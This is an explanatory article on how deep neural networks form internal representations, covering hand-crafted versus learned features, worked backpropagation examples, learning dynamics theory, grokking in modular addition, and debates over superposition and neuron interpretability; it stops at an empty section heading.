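# How deep neural networks form internal representations, and how much of them developers choose

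## What developers write and what training fills in

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers write the arithmetic, but most of the numbers in it are set by an automatic procedure called training, which adjusts them until the outputs are good. Inside a trained network, patterns of numbers stand for things in the input, such as edges, dogs, or the mood of a film review. These patterns are the network's representations.

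### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias, which counts as one more weight), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) define as f(z) = max(z, 0). It turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

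A very small network can detect an edge between two neighbouring pixels. Its inputs are the brightness of each pixel, and its output should be positive when there is an edge. If the left pixel is 0.9 and the right one is 0.2, hidden neuron A, with weights 1 and −1, computes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Hidden neuron B, with weights −1 and 1, computes −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. The output neuron multiplies both activations by 2, adds a bias of −0.5 and applies no ReLU, so the output is 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.9. Swapping the pixels swaps the activations of A and B, so the output is still 0.9. If both pixels are 0.55, the output is −0.5. Engineers call this calculation from input to output a forward pass.

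The hidden layer is necessary even here, because any single weighted sum that is positive for both edges is also positive for the even grey halfway between them. It is easy to say what the hidden neurons represent, because a person picked the weights so that A would stand for "brighter on the left" and B for "brighter on the right".

In training, a procedure called gradient descent sets the weights instead of a person. Developers define a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones they want. If the right answer for the first pair of pixels is 1, and the loss is half the squared difference, the loss is 0.005. Raising the weight between A and the output from 2 to 2.1 changes the output to 0.97 and lowers the loss to 0.00045. Gradient descent works out, for all the weights at once, which small changes would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over many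 examples.

A language model is a network that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training sets like any other weights. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that vectors are useful because words with very similar ones, such as Tuesday and Thursday, have very similar effects on the rest of the network's computation, so the network can apply what it learns about one day to the other. Developers first train the network to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then turn the base model into an assistant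 through post-training, which is further training, often on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers.

### Features written by hand

In tabular data, people decide what each column records before any network processes the data. A credit application, for example, has columns for income, age and late payments. Each column is a ready-made feature, which is one property that a network can represent. Pixels and raw text are unstructured data. A brightness of 0.9 at one spot in a photograph, for example, means almost nothing by itself.

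LeCun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may differ greatly pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, against similar backgrounds, may be almost identical. A classifier that adds up weighted pixels cannot group the two dogs together while excluding the wolf. So for decades engineers first wrote a feature extractor, a program that turned pixels into more informative quantities, and the machine learned only how to weight those quantities.

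In vision, the quantities were mostly descriptions of edges and gradients, the directions in which brightness changes. David Lowe decided what to measure and how in his well-known scale-invariant feature transform of 1999. It picks out distinctive points in an image and summarises the gradients around each one in a form that stays stable when the image is resized or rotated.

Engineers who worked on language wrote word lists and grammar rules. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 paper by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, tested how well such lists worked. Two computer science graduate students each chose words they thought would indicate a positive or negative film review, such as "dazzling", "gripping", "awful" and "boring". Counting those words sorted 1,400 reviews, half of them positive, with 58% accuracy for one student's list and 64% for the other's, where guessing would give 50%. One list produced a tie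 on three reviews out of four, largely because none of its words appeared. The researchers then made their own list after looking at word counts, including those from the test reviews, and reached 69%. It contained the question mark and "still", which few people would think to include. Reviewers use "still" in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing". When a learning algorithm set the weights for all 16,165 words that occurred at least four times, the best accuracy was 82.9%.

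Pang and colleagues also wrote in a small grammar rule that marked every word between a "not" and the next punctuation mark as negated. Removing the rule made almost no difference, though accuracy fell slightly on average. Their best classifier was still only partly learned, because people had decided to represent each review only by which words were present, ignoring their order, and training determined only how much each word counted.

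### How learned features took over

In the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, people fixed the connections of the units between input and output by hand. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) called these units "feature analysers" and said they were not true hidden units because "they do not learn representations". Their procedure, backpropagation, carries the error at the output backwards through the layers, so that gradient descent can adjust hidden units without anyone specifying their correct values. Several groups found the idea independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

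One of their demonstrations used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees yield 104 facts, such as that a particular woman is Colin's aunt. The network received a person and a relationship and had to switch on the unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English, or young, or from one side of the family. The person's signal then passed through six hidden units. After training on 100 of the facts, the network also got the other four right. The weights into the six units showed that one mainly encoded whether the person was English or Italian, another the person's generation, and another their branch of the family.

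This was a toy problem, and for a long time networks with many layers were very hard to train on anything bigger. Most computer vision researchers believed that a system had to be based on a detailed human understanding of the task. In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that, in hindsight, the networks of the 1980s did not have enough labelled data or computing power.

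AlexNet took in raw pixel values with an average subtracted, and training set its 60 million weights using 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A version of AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer vision researchers then quickly abandoned their hand-engineered methods.

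Developers still put knowledge into the network, though they no longer listed the things it should look for. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in the image, which assumes that a pattern can appear anywhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe such networks as making "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". They also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph under the same label, which pushes a network towards treating a dog that faces left like one that faces right.

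### The four choices

What do developers still choose, then? Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four components that characterise a deep learning system. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and functions, with the weights left blank. The data are the training examples. The task is the objective, the loss that training should lower. The learning rule says how the weights change at each step, and it includes their starting values and settings such as the size of the steps. Together these make up the training recipe. The recipes of 1986 and 2012 differ enormously in scale and hardly at all in kind:

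| Part of the recipe | Family-tree network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Five layers, with 6 hidden units for the person and 6 for the relationship, then 12, then 6 | Eight layers with weights, five of them convolutional; 650,000 neurons |
| Data | 100 facts about relatives | 1.2 million labelled photographs, with shifted and mirrored copies |
| Task | Reduce the squared difference between actual and desired outputs | Raise the probability of the correct label |
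| Learning rule | Gradient descent from small random weights, 1,500 sweeps through the data | Gradient descent, five to six days on two graphics processors |

Neither recipe has an entry for generation, or for fur.

Calling neural networks black boxes is misleading in one respect, because "nothing about the learning process is hidden," as Simon and colleagues write. Developers write the update equation and can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which is more than scientists in most fields can measure in the systems they study. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle. The four components interact in non-linear ways, no one has found a simple description of the data, and modern systems have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens. The researchers consider following the weights one at a time "all but hopeless" and expect a theory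 of averages and regularities instead, somewhat like the physics of gases. They concede that present methods came largely from trial and error.

The point seems right, but only for people who have the recipe and the weights. A customer who can only send questions to a commercial model and read its answers cannot record its activations. Recording activations also doesn't reveal what they represent. A developer could print every activation that a photograph of a Samoyed produces and still not know which of them, if any, represent fur.

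### Written in, trained for, emergent

Developers control some representations more than others, and the family-tree network has clear examples of three degrees of control. The input unit for Colin is written in, because the researchers decided that only this unit would be on for Colin. A representation is trained for when developers seek it through labels, data or penalties and training determines its form. The network's answers are trained for, because Rumelhart and colleagues specified which output units should come on for "Colin" and "has aunt", and training found weights that produced this result. The hidden unit for generation is emergent, meaning that nobody specified it and it arose because it helped with the objective.

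The representations that emerge in training still depend a good deal on how developers design the data and the network. The researchers gave the two family trees the same structure and made the network encode 24 people with six units, so describing an English person and their Italian counterpart in nearly the same way saved space and lowered the error. Such a code would presumably have been of little use if the trees had been unrelated.

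Some representations are partly chosen by developers and partly emergent. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units, without sentiment labels, to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then found one unit that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. They state openly that they chose the reviews because they wanted good representations of sentiment. The network's representation of sentiment is therefore closer to something they trained for, through their choice of data, though the result is often described as purely emergent. The concentration of so much of that representation in a single unit is emergent, because nothing in the training recipe specified it.

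Training produces some representations that developers expect and others that surprise them. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the team was "very surprised" by the sentiment unit. By contrast, developers who train an image network today fully expect edge detectors to form in its first layer, even though they don't specify any. Neuroscientists and psychologists had proposed hierarchies of feature detectors before anyone knew how to train one.

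Whether anyone can find a representation once it has formed is a separate question, and it matters when, for instance, the law requires someone to explain a decision. People can find representations they did not expect. Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit while fitting a simple classifier to the network's activations, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one stood out. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the results were mostly favourable or unfavourable to match. They were fortunate that one unit held so much of the information, because the same information spread thinly over thousands of units could have served the classifier just as well without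 producing a sentiment neuron for them to find.

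## How gradient descent turns data into features

### One step of backpropagation

Gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, and hidden units acquire features as a by-product. This happens even in a network with a single hidden unit. Its inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and its output should be 1 for an edge and −1 for an even patch. The unit starts with a weight of 0.1 on each pixel, a weight of 0.5 connects it to the output, and there are no biases. The two training pictures are an edge with pixels 0.9 and 0.2, and an even grey patch with both pixels at 0.55. The pixels add up to 1.1 in both pictures, so both produce an activation of 0.11 and an output of 0.055, and the unit can't yet tell the edge from the even patch.

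For the edge, the output is 0.945 too low. Multiplying that by the outgoing weight of 0.5 gives the unit's share of the error, and multiplying the share by each pixel's value gives an adjustment of +0.425 for the left weight and +0.095 for the right one. For the grey picture, the output is 1.055 too high, and the same calculation gives −0.290 for both weights. With a step size of 1, the left weight moves from 0.1 to 0.235 and the right weight from 0.1 to −0.096. The unit's activation is now 0.19 for the edge and 0.08 for the grey picture, so after one step it is a crude detector of "brighter on the left".

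Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, write the rule for updating the weights into a hidden layer as ΔW₁ = λ W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ, where λ is the step size, W₂ holds the outgoing weights, y − ŷ is the gap between the desired and the actual output, and x is the input. (The raised ᵀ swaps rows and columns.) With ReLU, a picture doesn't change the incoming weights of any unit that ReLU sets to zero for that picture. When the data contain edges of both kinds, the random starting weights therefore strongly influence which kind each unit comes to detect.

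The gradient descent rule does not specify what a hidden unit should represent. It shifts a unit's weights towards inputs that tend to be present when more activity in that unit would lower the loss. The unit therefore comes to encode whatever combination of inputs lowers the loss, whether or not people have a word for it. In this example, the network was trained to produce the outputs, and the edge detector emerged from that training.

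### Strong patterns first

Over thousands of examples, most of the pushes on the weights cancel, and those that remain reflect the regularities of the training set. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed exactly which regularities a deep linear network learns first. Such a network has several layers of weights but no ReLU or similar function between them. It can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but it learns differently because its output depends on weights multiplied together.

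The later paper uses a toy example with four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. Each item has its own input unit, and the network must produce the item's properties, such as moving, flying or having petals. The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra, breaks the table of items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern separates the two animals and their properties from the two plants and theirs. Weaker patterns separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Each pattern has a strength s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data.

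For each pattern, let a be the strength of the path into the hidden layer and b the strength of the path out of it. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). While both are close to zero, each holds the other back and almost nothing happens. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the other, until the product ab reaches s and growth stops. If a and b start out equal, the product u = ab follows

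u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) · exp(−2st/τ)),

where u₀ is the starting value and τ is a time scale set by the learning rate. With u₀ = 0.01, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 3 at 0.95τ and a pattern of strength 1 only at 2.30τ. A network with a single layer of weights takes about 0.69τ for either.

| Time | Strength 3, two layers | Strength 1, two layers | Either pattern, one layer |
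|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 6% | 3% | about 40% |
| 1τ | 57% | 7% | about 63% |
| 2τ | almost 100% | 36% | about 87% |
| 3τ | almost 100% | 80% | about 95% |

Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper. If u₀ is one millionth, the stronger pattern stays below a tenth of its final value for about 2.1τ, then climbs to nine tenths in 0.73τ.

The hidden layer changes along with the output. Saxe and colleagues show that item i's position along a pattern is √u(t) · vᵢ, where vᵢ measures how strongly the item belongs to one side or the other. Animals and plants therefore move apart first, and canary and salmon separate later. In between, the network makes a temporary mistake that a single-layer network never makes. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises because it has learned that salmon are animals and that some animals fly. The prediction falls again once the network has learned to tell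 fish from birds.

In the toy example, developers write in the item codes and train for the properties, while the animal–plant distinction emerges in the hidden layer. The data determine which distinctions the layer represents but not which neurons represent them, because the whole hidden code can be rotated without changing the output.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially aligned starting weights. Simulations that started from small random weights came close to it. A network with a non-linear function also came close on one task with 32 items, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement is "likely to be problem dependent". Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

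Some features of language models also form early in training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from seven points in training in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and matched features over time by the tokens that activate them. About 50 emergent features in each model lasted through most of training. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were in place after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps.

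This fits the idea that networks learn strong regularities first, but it is only a weak test. The researchers didn't measure how strong the corresponding patterns in the text were, and they had no saved copies of the network between step 0 and step 1,000, when most of the change happened. Roughly a third of the lasting features were faintly active before the first update, so in those cases training amplified something already present in the random starting weights.

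### Lazy and rich learning

A network can fit its training data while its hidden activations hardly change, which theorists call lazy learning. They call it rich learning when the hidden features adapt to the data, as the account above assumes.

Lazy learning is possible because a large network has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly. The output is then very nearly its starting value plus the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the output's initial sensitivity to that weight. These sensitivities depend on the input but stay fixed during training, so they act as ready-made features, and training only sets how much each one counts. The film-review classifiers of 2002 worked the same way, except that people chose their features, while a lazy network's features come from its architecture and random initial weights.

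Simon and colleagues reproduce a simple experiment from 2019 in which a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three. The result depended on a constant that multiplied the student's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew much larger and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. A large multiplier turns tiny changes in the weights into large changes in the output, so the student fits the teacher before its features change much. Large starting weights have a similar effect.

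Width matters for a related reason. In a very wide layer with conventionally scaled starting weights, each neuron needs to shift only a little for the output to shift a lot, and in the limit of infinite width the hidden activations don't change at all. Theorists avoid this by shrinking the last layer's weights in proportion to the width instead of its square root, which forces the neurons to shift further. So a developer who picks a scaling rule, perhaps only to keep training stable, also affects whether the network learns features or keeps its random ones.

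Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model further on new examples) is close to lazy training. If so, much of post-training would reweight features the model already has. Simon and colleagues mention this only briefly, so it's probably wise not to rely on it too much.

Rich learning does not always improve predictions. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated what a single gradient step does to a very wide linear network. Every layer gains one new component that points towards the target, with strengths in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 across the first three layers. These new features improve predictions on new data only when the inputs vary strongly along a direction that matters for the answer. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new features never predict better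 than well-tuned fixed ones.

How much architecture matters can also depend on how strongly the data drive learning. A recurrent network reuses one set of weights at every step, while an ordinary deep network has separate weights for each layer. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks with one input and one final answer, both kinds form the same representations as long as the learning signal is weak. Above a threshold, only the recurrent network's representations become similar from one step to the next. This similarity is emergent, since developers don't specify it, but it results from their choice of architecture. The researchers checked this with only four input patterns.

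### Predicting which features form

Theorists would like to predict a network's features from its data. One candidate is the neural feature ansatz, a rule of thumb for trained networks that Simon and colleagues give as

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over x of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

W₁ holds the first layer's weights, and the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The formula means that the first layer amplifies the input directions to which the output is most sensitive, averaged over the data. The hand-built edge detector from the previous section fits this rule. Its two hidden neurons have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its output changes when one pixel gets brighter relative to the other but not when both brighten equally. Both sides of the formula are multiples of the same matrix, though this must be true of any network whose first layer responds to only one input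 direction.

The rule is inexact in real networks, but it often predicts the most important first-layer directions very well, and similar rules hold in deeper layers. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues derive it as a special case of a wider hypothesis that a layer's activations, weights and gradients all align during training. They attribute this alignment to a balance between the random noise in gradient descent and the pressure to keep weights small. They report that the alignment can break down, for instance in early layers.

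The ansatz is limited as a forecast because the sensitivities on its right-hand side are those of the trained network. Using it requires first training a network, or at least fitting some other predictor.

Neural Low-Degree Filtering starts from the labels instead. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose it as a simplified stand-in for the early part of training. For each layer it computes the matrix

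C = average of y · zzᵀ,

where z is the current representation of an example and y is its label, shifted so that the labels average zero. The method then keeps the leading eigenvectors of C, which are the directions whose squared activation goes most closely with the label. It mixes these at random, passes them through a non-linear function, and repeats the procedure for the next layer.

Two pixels are again enough to test this. The data are two edges, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), with label 1, and two copies of the even grey with label −1. Averaging the pixels weighted by their labels gives exactly zero, so no weighted sum of the pixels is correlated with the label. But C has 0.061 in its diagonal entries and −0.061 in the other two, so its leading direction is left minus right, which is an edge detector found without gradient descent.

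Dandi and colleagues justify the shortcut by showing that when starting weights are tiny, and smaller still in later layers, gradient descent at first stretches each neuron along these same directions. They also predict that a feature will appear only when its correlation with the label exceeds the chance fluctuations, which shrink as the number of examples grows. Depth helps when each layer makes the next useful feature easier to detect. In one artificial task with 100 inputs, learning features layer by layer takes on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with on the order of 100 million for fixed features.

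They tested the method on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, sorted into animals and vehicles. Applied to raw pixels, it produced a colour-sensitive filter and then contrast and edge filters much like those that trained networks develop. The animal–vehicle distinction is trained for, but the filters are emergent even here, because the formula specifies how to select directions and contains nothing about edges. Individual directions became stable at close to the predicted number of photographs. That result concerns only the method's own features, so a comparison with four-layer networks trained by gradient descent was a more demanding test. Each layer moved towards the predicted features in turn when the researchers trained one layer at a time, but these separate steps disappeared when they trained all the layers together, as people normally do.

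The method matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training had just begun. With more data and longer training, gradient descent did better, so it must learn something that the method misses. The theory does not yet cover late training or attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer.

### A network taken apart

None of these theories describes what a finished network computes with its features, but researchers have worked that out in full for a few very small tasks. The best-known is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

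In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary token, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on nearly all the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Other researchers had reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, the year before.

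Inside, the network had placed the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). Later parts of the network combine these using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The sine has a matching identity. The network uses both results to compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, and this value is largest when c is correct. With a single frequency, the margin would be tiny, with the right answer scoring 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the margin because only the right answer is at the peak of all five waves.

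There is strong evidence that the network uses this Fourier method. The five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the remainder had been noise. Developers wrote in the tokens for the numbers and trained the network to produce the answers. The circles and the trigonometry were emergent, and probably few people would have thought of adding whole numbers this way.

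Nanda and colleagues could then follow the method as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the Fourier method grew steadily, but accuracy on new pairs barely moved. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution was swamping the general one. Accuracy on new pairs improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised part. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which favours solutions with small weights. Without it or some similar pressure, these networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, the delay vanished. Whether a network groks therefore depends on two ordinary training choices, the weight decay and the amount of training data.

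### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn more than one algorithm for addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same Fourier method, with its circles and trigonometry, in a recurrent network. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that a small change to the transformer produces a different algorithm.

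Two nearly identical networks learned to add hours on a 59-hour clock. One had standard attention, which calculates from the tokens how much of each to mix in, while the other mixed them in fixed proportions. Both networks arranged their embeddings in circles, so anyone who looked only at the embeddings would have thought the networks had found the same solution.

The network with standard attention used the method just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. That method must multiply numbers derived from a by numbers derived from b, and attention makes this possible. The network with fixed proportions instead found the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines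 look like slices of a pizza. To identify the slice, the network needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute.

The pizza method has a weak spot. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
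- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the clock network with three got 100%. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the isolated circles' scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

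They then varied the network's width and gradually changed the strength of attention from one design to the other. Networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some ran several imperfect pizzas side by side, and some used no circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variants share one abstract scheme. That may well be right, but networks sharing a scheme would still differ in how they reach their answers and where they are weakest. A later section discusses whether different networks converge.

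Developers can influence which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues could produce either the clock or the pizza by adjusting one setting. They knew what the setting did only because they had analyzed the trained networks, and Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing a single one-layer network took a great deal of manual work. A developer who fixed the attention to save computing time would have chosen the pizza without knowing there was a choice. Test accuracy would not have shown which method the network used, since both can add correctly.

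## Whether single neurons stand for single concepts

Nanda and colleagues analyzed their one-layer network by hand. A large language model can have over a million neurons, so nobody can analyze it that way unless its parts make sense separately. This would be easiest if each neuron stood for one concept. Someone who wanted to know why a model had rejected a loan application could then list the active neurons and look up what each one stood for.

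The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found appears to stand for a single concept, but many other neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. A well-known example in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like that, a list of the active ones explains very little.

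### Five features in two neurons

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Researchers studied it in 2022 with toy models, small networks trained to compress made-up features into a narrower hidden layer and reconstruct them at the output. The researchers chose the features and the training objective, but the arrangement of features in the hidden layer emerged during training.

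With five rarely active features and two hidden neurons, training can arrange the features as a regular pentagon. Each feature is an arrow from the centre to one corner, and the arrow's two coordinates are the activations of the two neurons when only that feature is active. To check for a feature, the network multiplies the hidden activations by the matching coordinates of that feature's arrow and adds the results. If the arrows have length 1 and one feature is active, this sum is the cosine of the angle between the active feature's arrow and the arrow being checked. The sum is 1 for the active feature, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for each of the other two.

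When only feature 1 is on, the other four readings should all be zero, but their squares add up to 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring feature 1. The scheme works because the rectifier, ReLU, turns both readings of −0.81 into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two smaller errors. The bias also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69, but arrows about 1.2 times as long, with a more negative bias to match, bring it back to 1.

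Two features at once can still cause trouble, as the readings before bias and ReLU show:

| Features on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When features 1 and 2 are both present, both come through, but their readings are too high. When features 1 and 3 are both present, they nearly cancel, and feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. After the bias and ReLU are applied in this second case, only feature 2 has a reading above zero.

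Such mix-ups are tolerable if they are rare. If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in 2.3% of inputs. A network that reserved its two neurons for two of the features would miss something whenever any of the other three was on, which is 14% of the time. If each feature is on half the time, two or more are on together in 81% of inputs, and overlapping storage is no longer worthwhile.

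Most concepts come up rarely. Few sentences mention Samoyeds, for example. A large layer also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Two random directions in a layer of 4,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.016, measured by cosine similarity.

The first neuron's activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neuron is hard to interpret because it responds to all five features. The mixture is also arbitrary, since rotating the pentagon would change these numbers but work just as well. This is why many researchers stopped interpreting neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features first.

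However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In the simplest, a network stores two features across two neurons as perpendicular directions, each diagonal to the neurons' axes. The features don't overlap, but both neurons respond to both of them.

### The evidence from InceptionV1

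Much of the field came to believe in superposition because of two examples in InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind them, now thinks he misread both. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that neurons are the natural units of a network and that most of them are readable as they stand. The essay came out on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata used to work at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models.

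The cat-and-car neuron turns out to detect a V shape. According to a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the things that activate it include pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. The earlier mistake came partly from a tool that generates the image a neuron responds to most. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that stray whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images.

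The second example was a circuit, a group of connected neurons. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a car feature into a set of what looked like dog neurons in a later layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In Leiphone's account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, including many cars and dogs, and send the signal to both the car and dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

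He and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Developers made the layer's concepts much easier to read by choosing a better architecture, but they did not choose any of the concepts, which still emerged in training.

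If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix concepts. Cammarata trained versions of a network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Leiphone also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one responded to curves at angles that ten separate detectors had previously covered.

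This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because we would most expect unrelated features to share neurons in a crowded layer. It isn't decisive, because the toy networks of 2022 also dropped less important features when they lacked room for all of them, so a layer of ten neurons may have lost most of its features. "Easily interpretable" is also Cammarata's judgment of his own network.

### How a neuron acquires several jobs

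Cammarata accepts that some neurons respond to very different things. He attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's range grows during training the way a tree branch puts out smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

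Nobody specified this neuron, so it is emergent on either account. The accounts differ over why its inputs share a neuron. Under superposition, the inputs share it because they seldom occur together, and many other groupings would have worked about as well. Under recursive generalization, each new input resembles an earlier one, so a person can work out why the neuron responds to it.

Two or three associations can link almost anything, so it is unclear which groupings this explanation would rule out. Leiphone's summary includes a neuron whose responses spread from rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round shapes and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Saved copies of the network from different points in training partly address this problem, since they show whether the intermediate steps appeared in that order. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

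### What counts as one job

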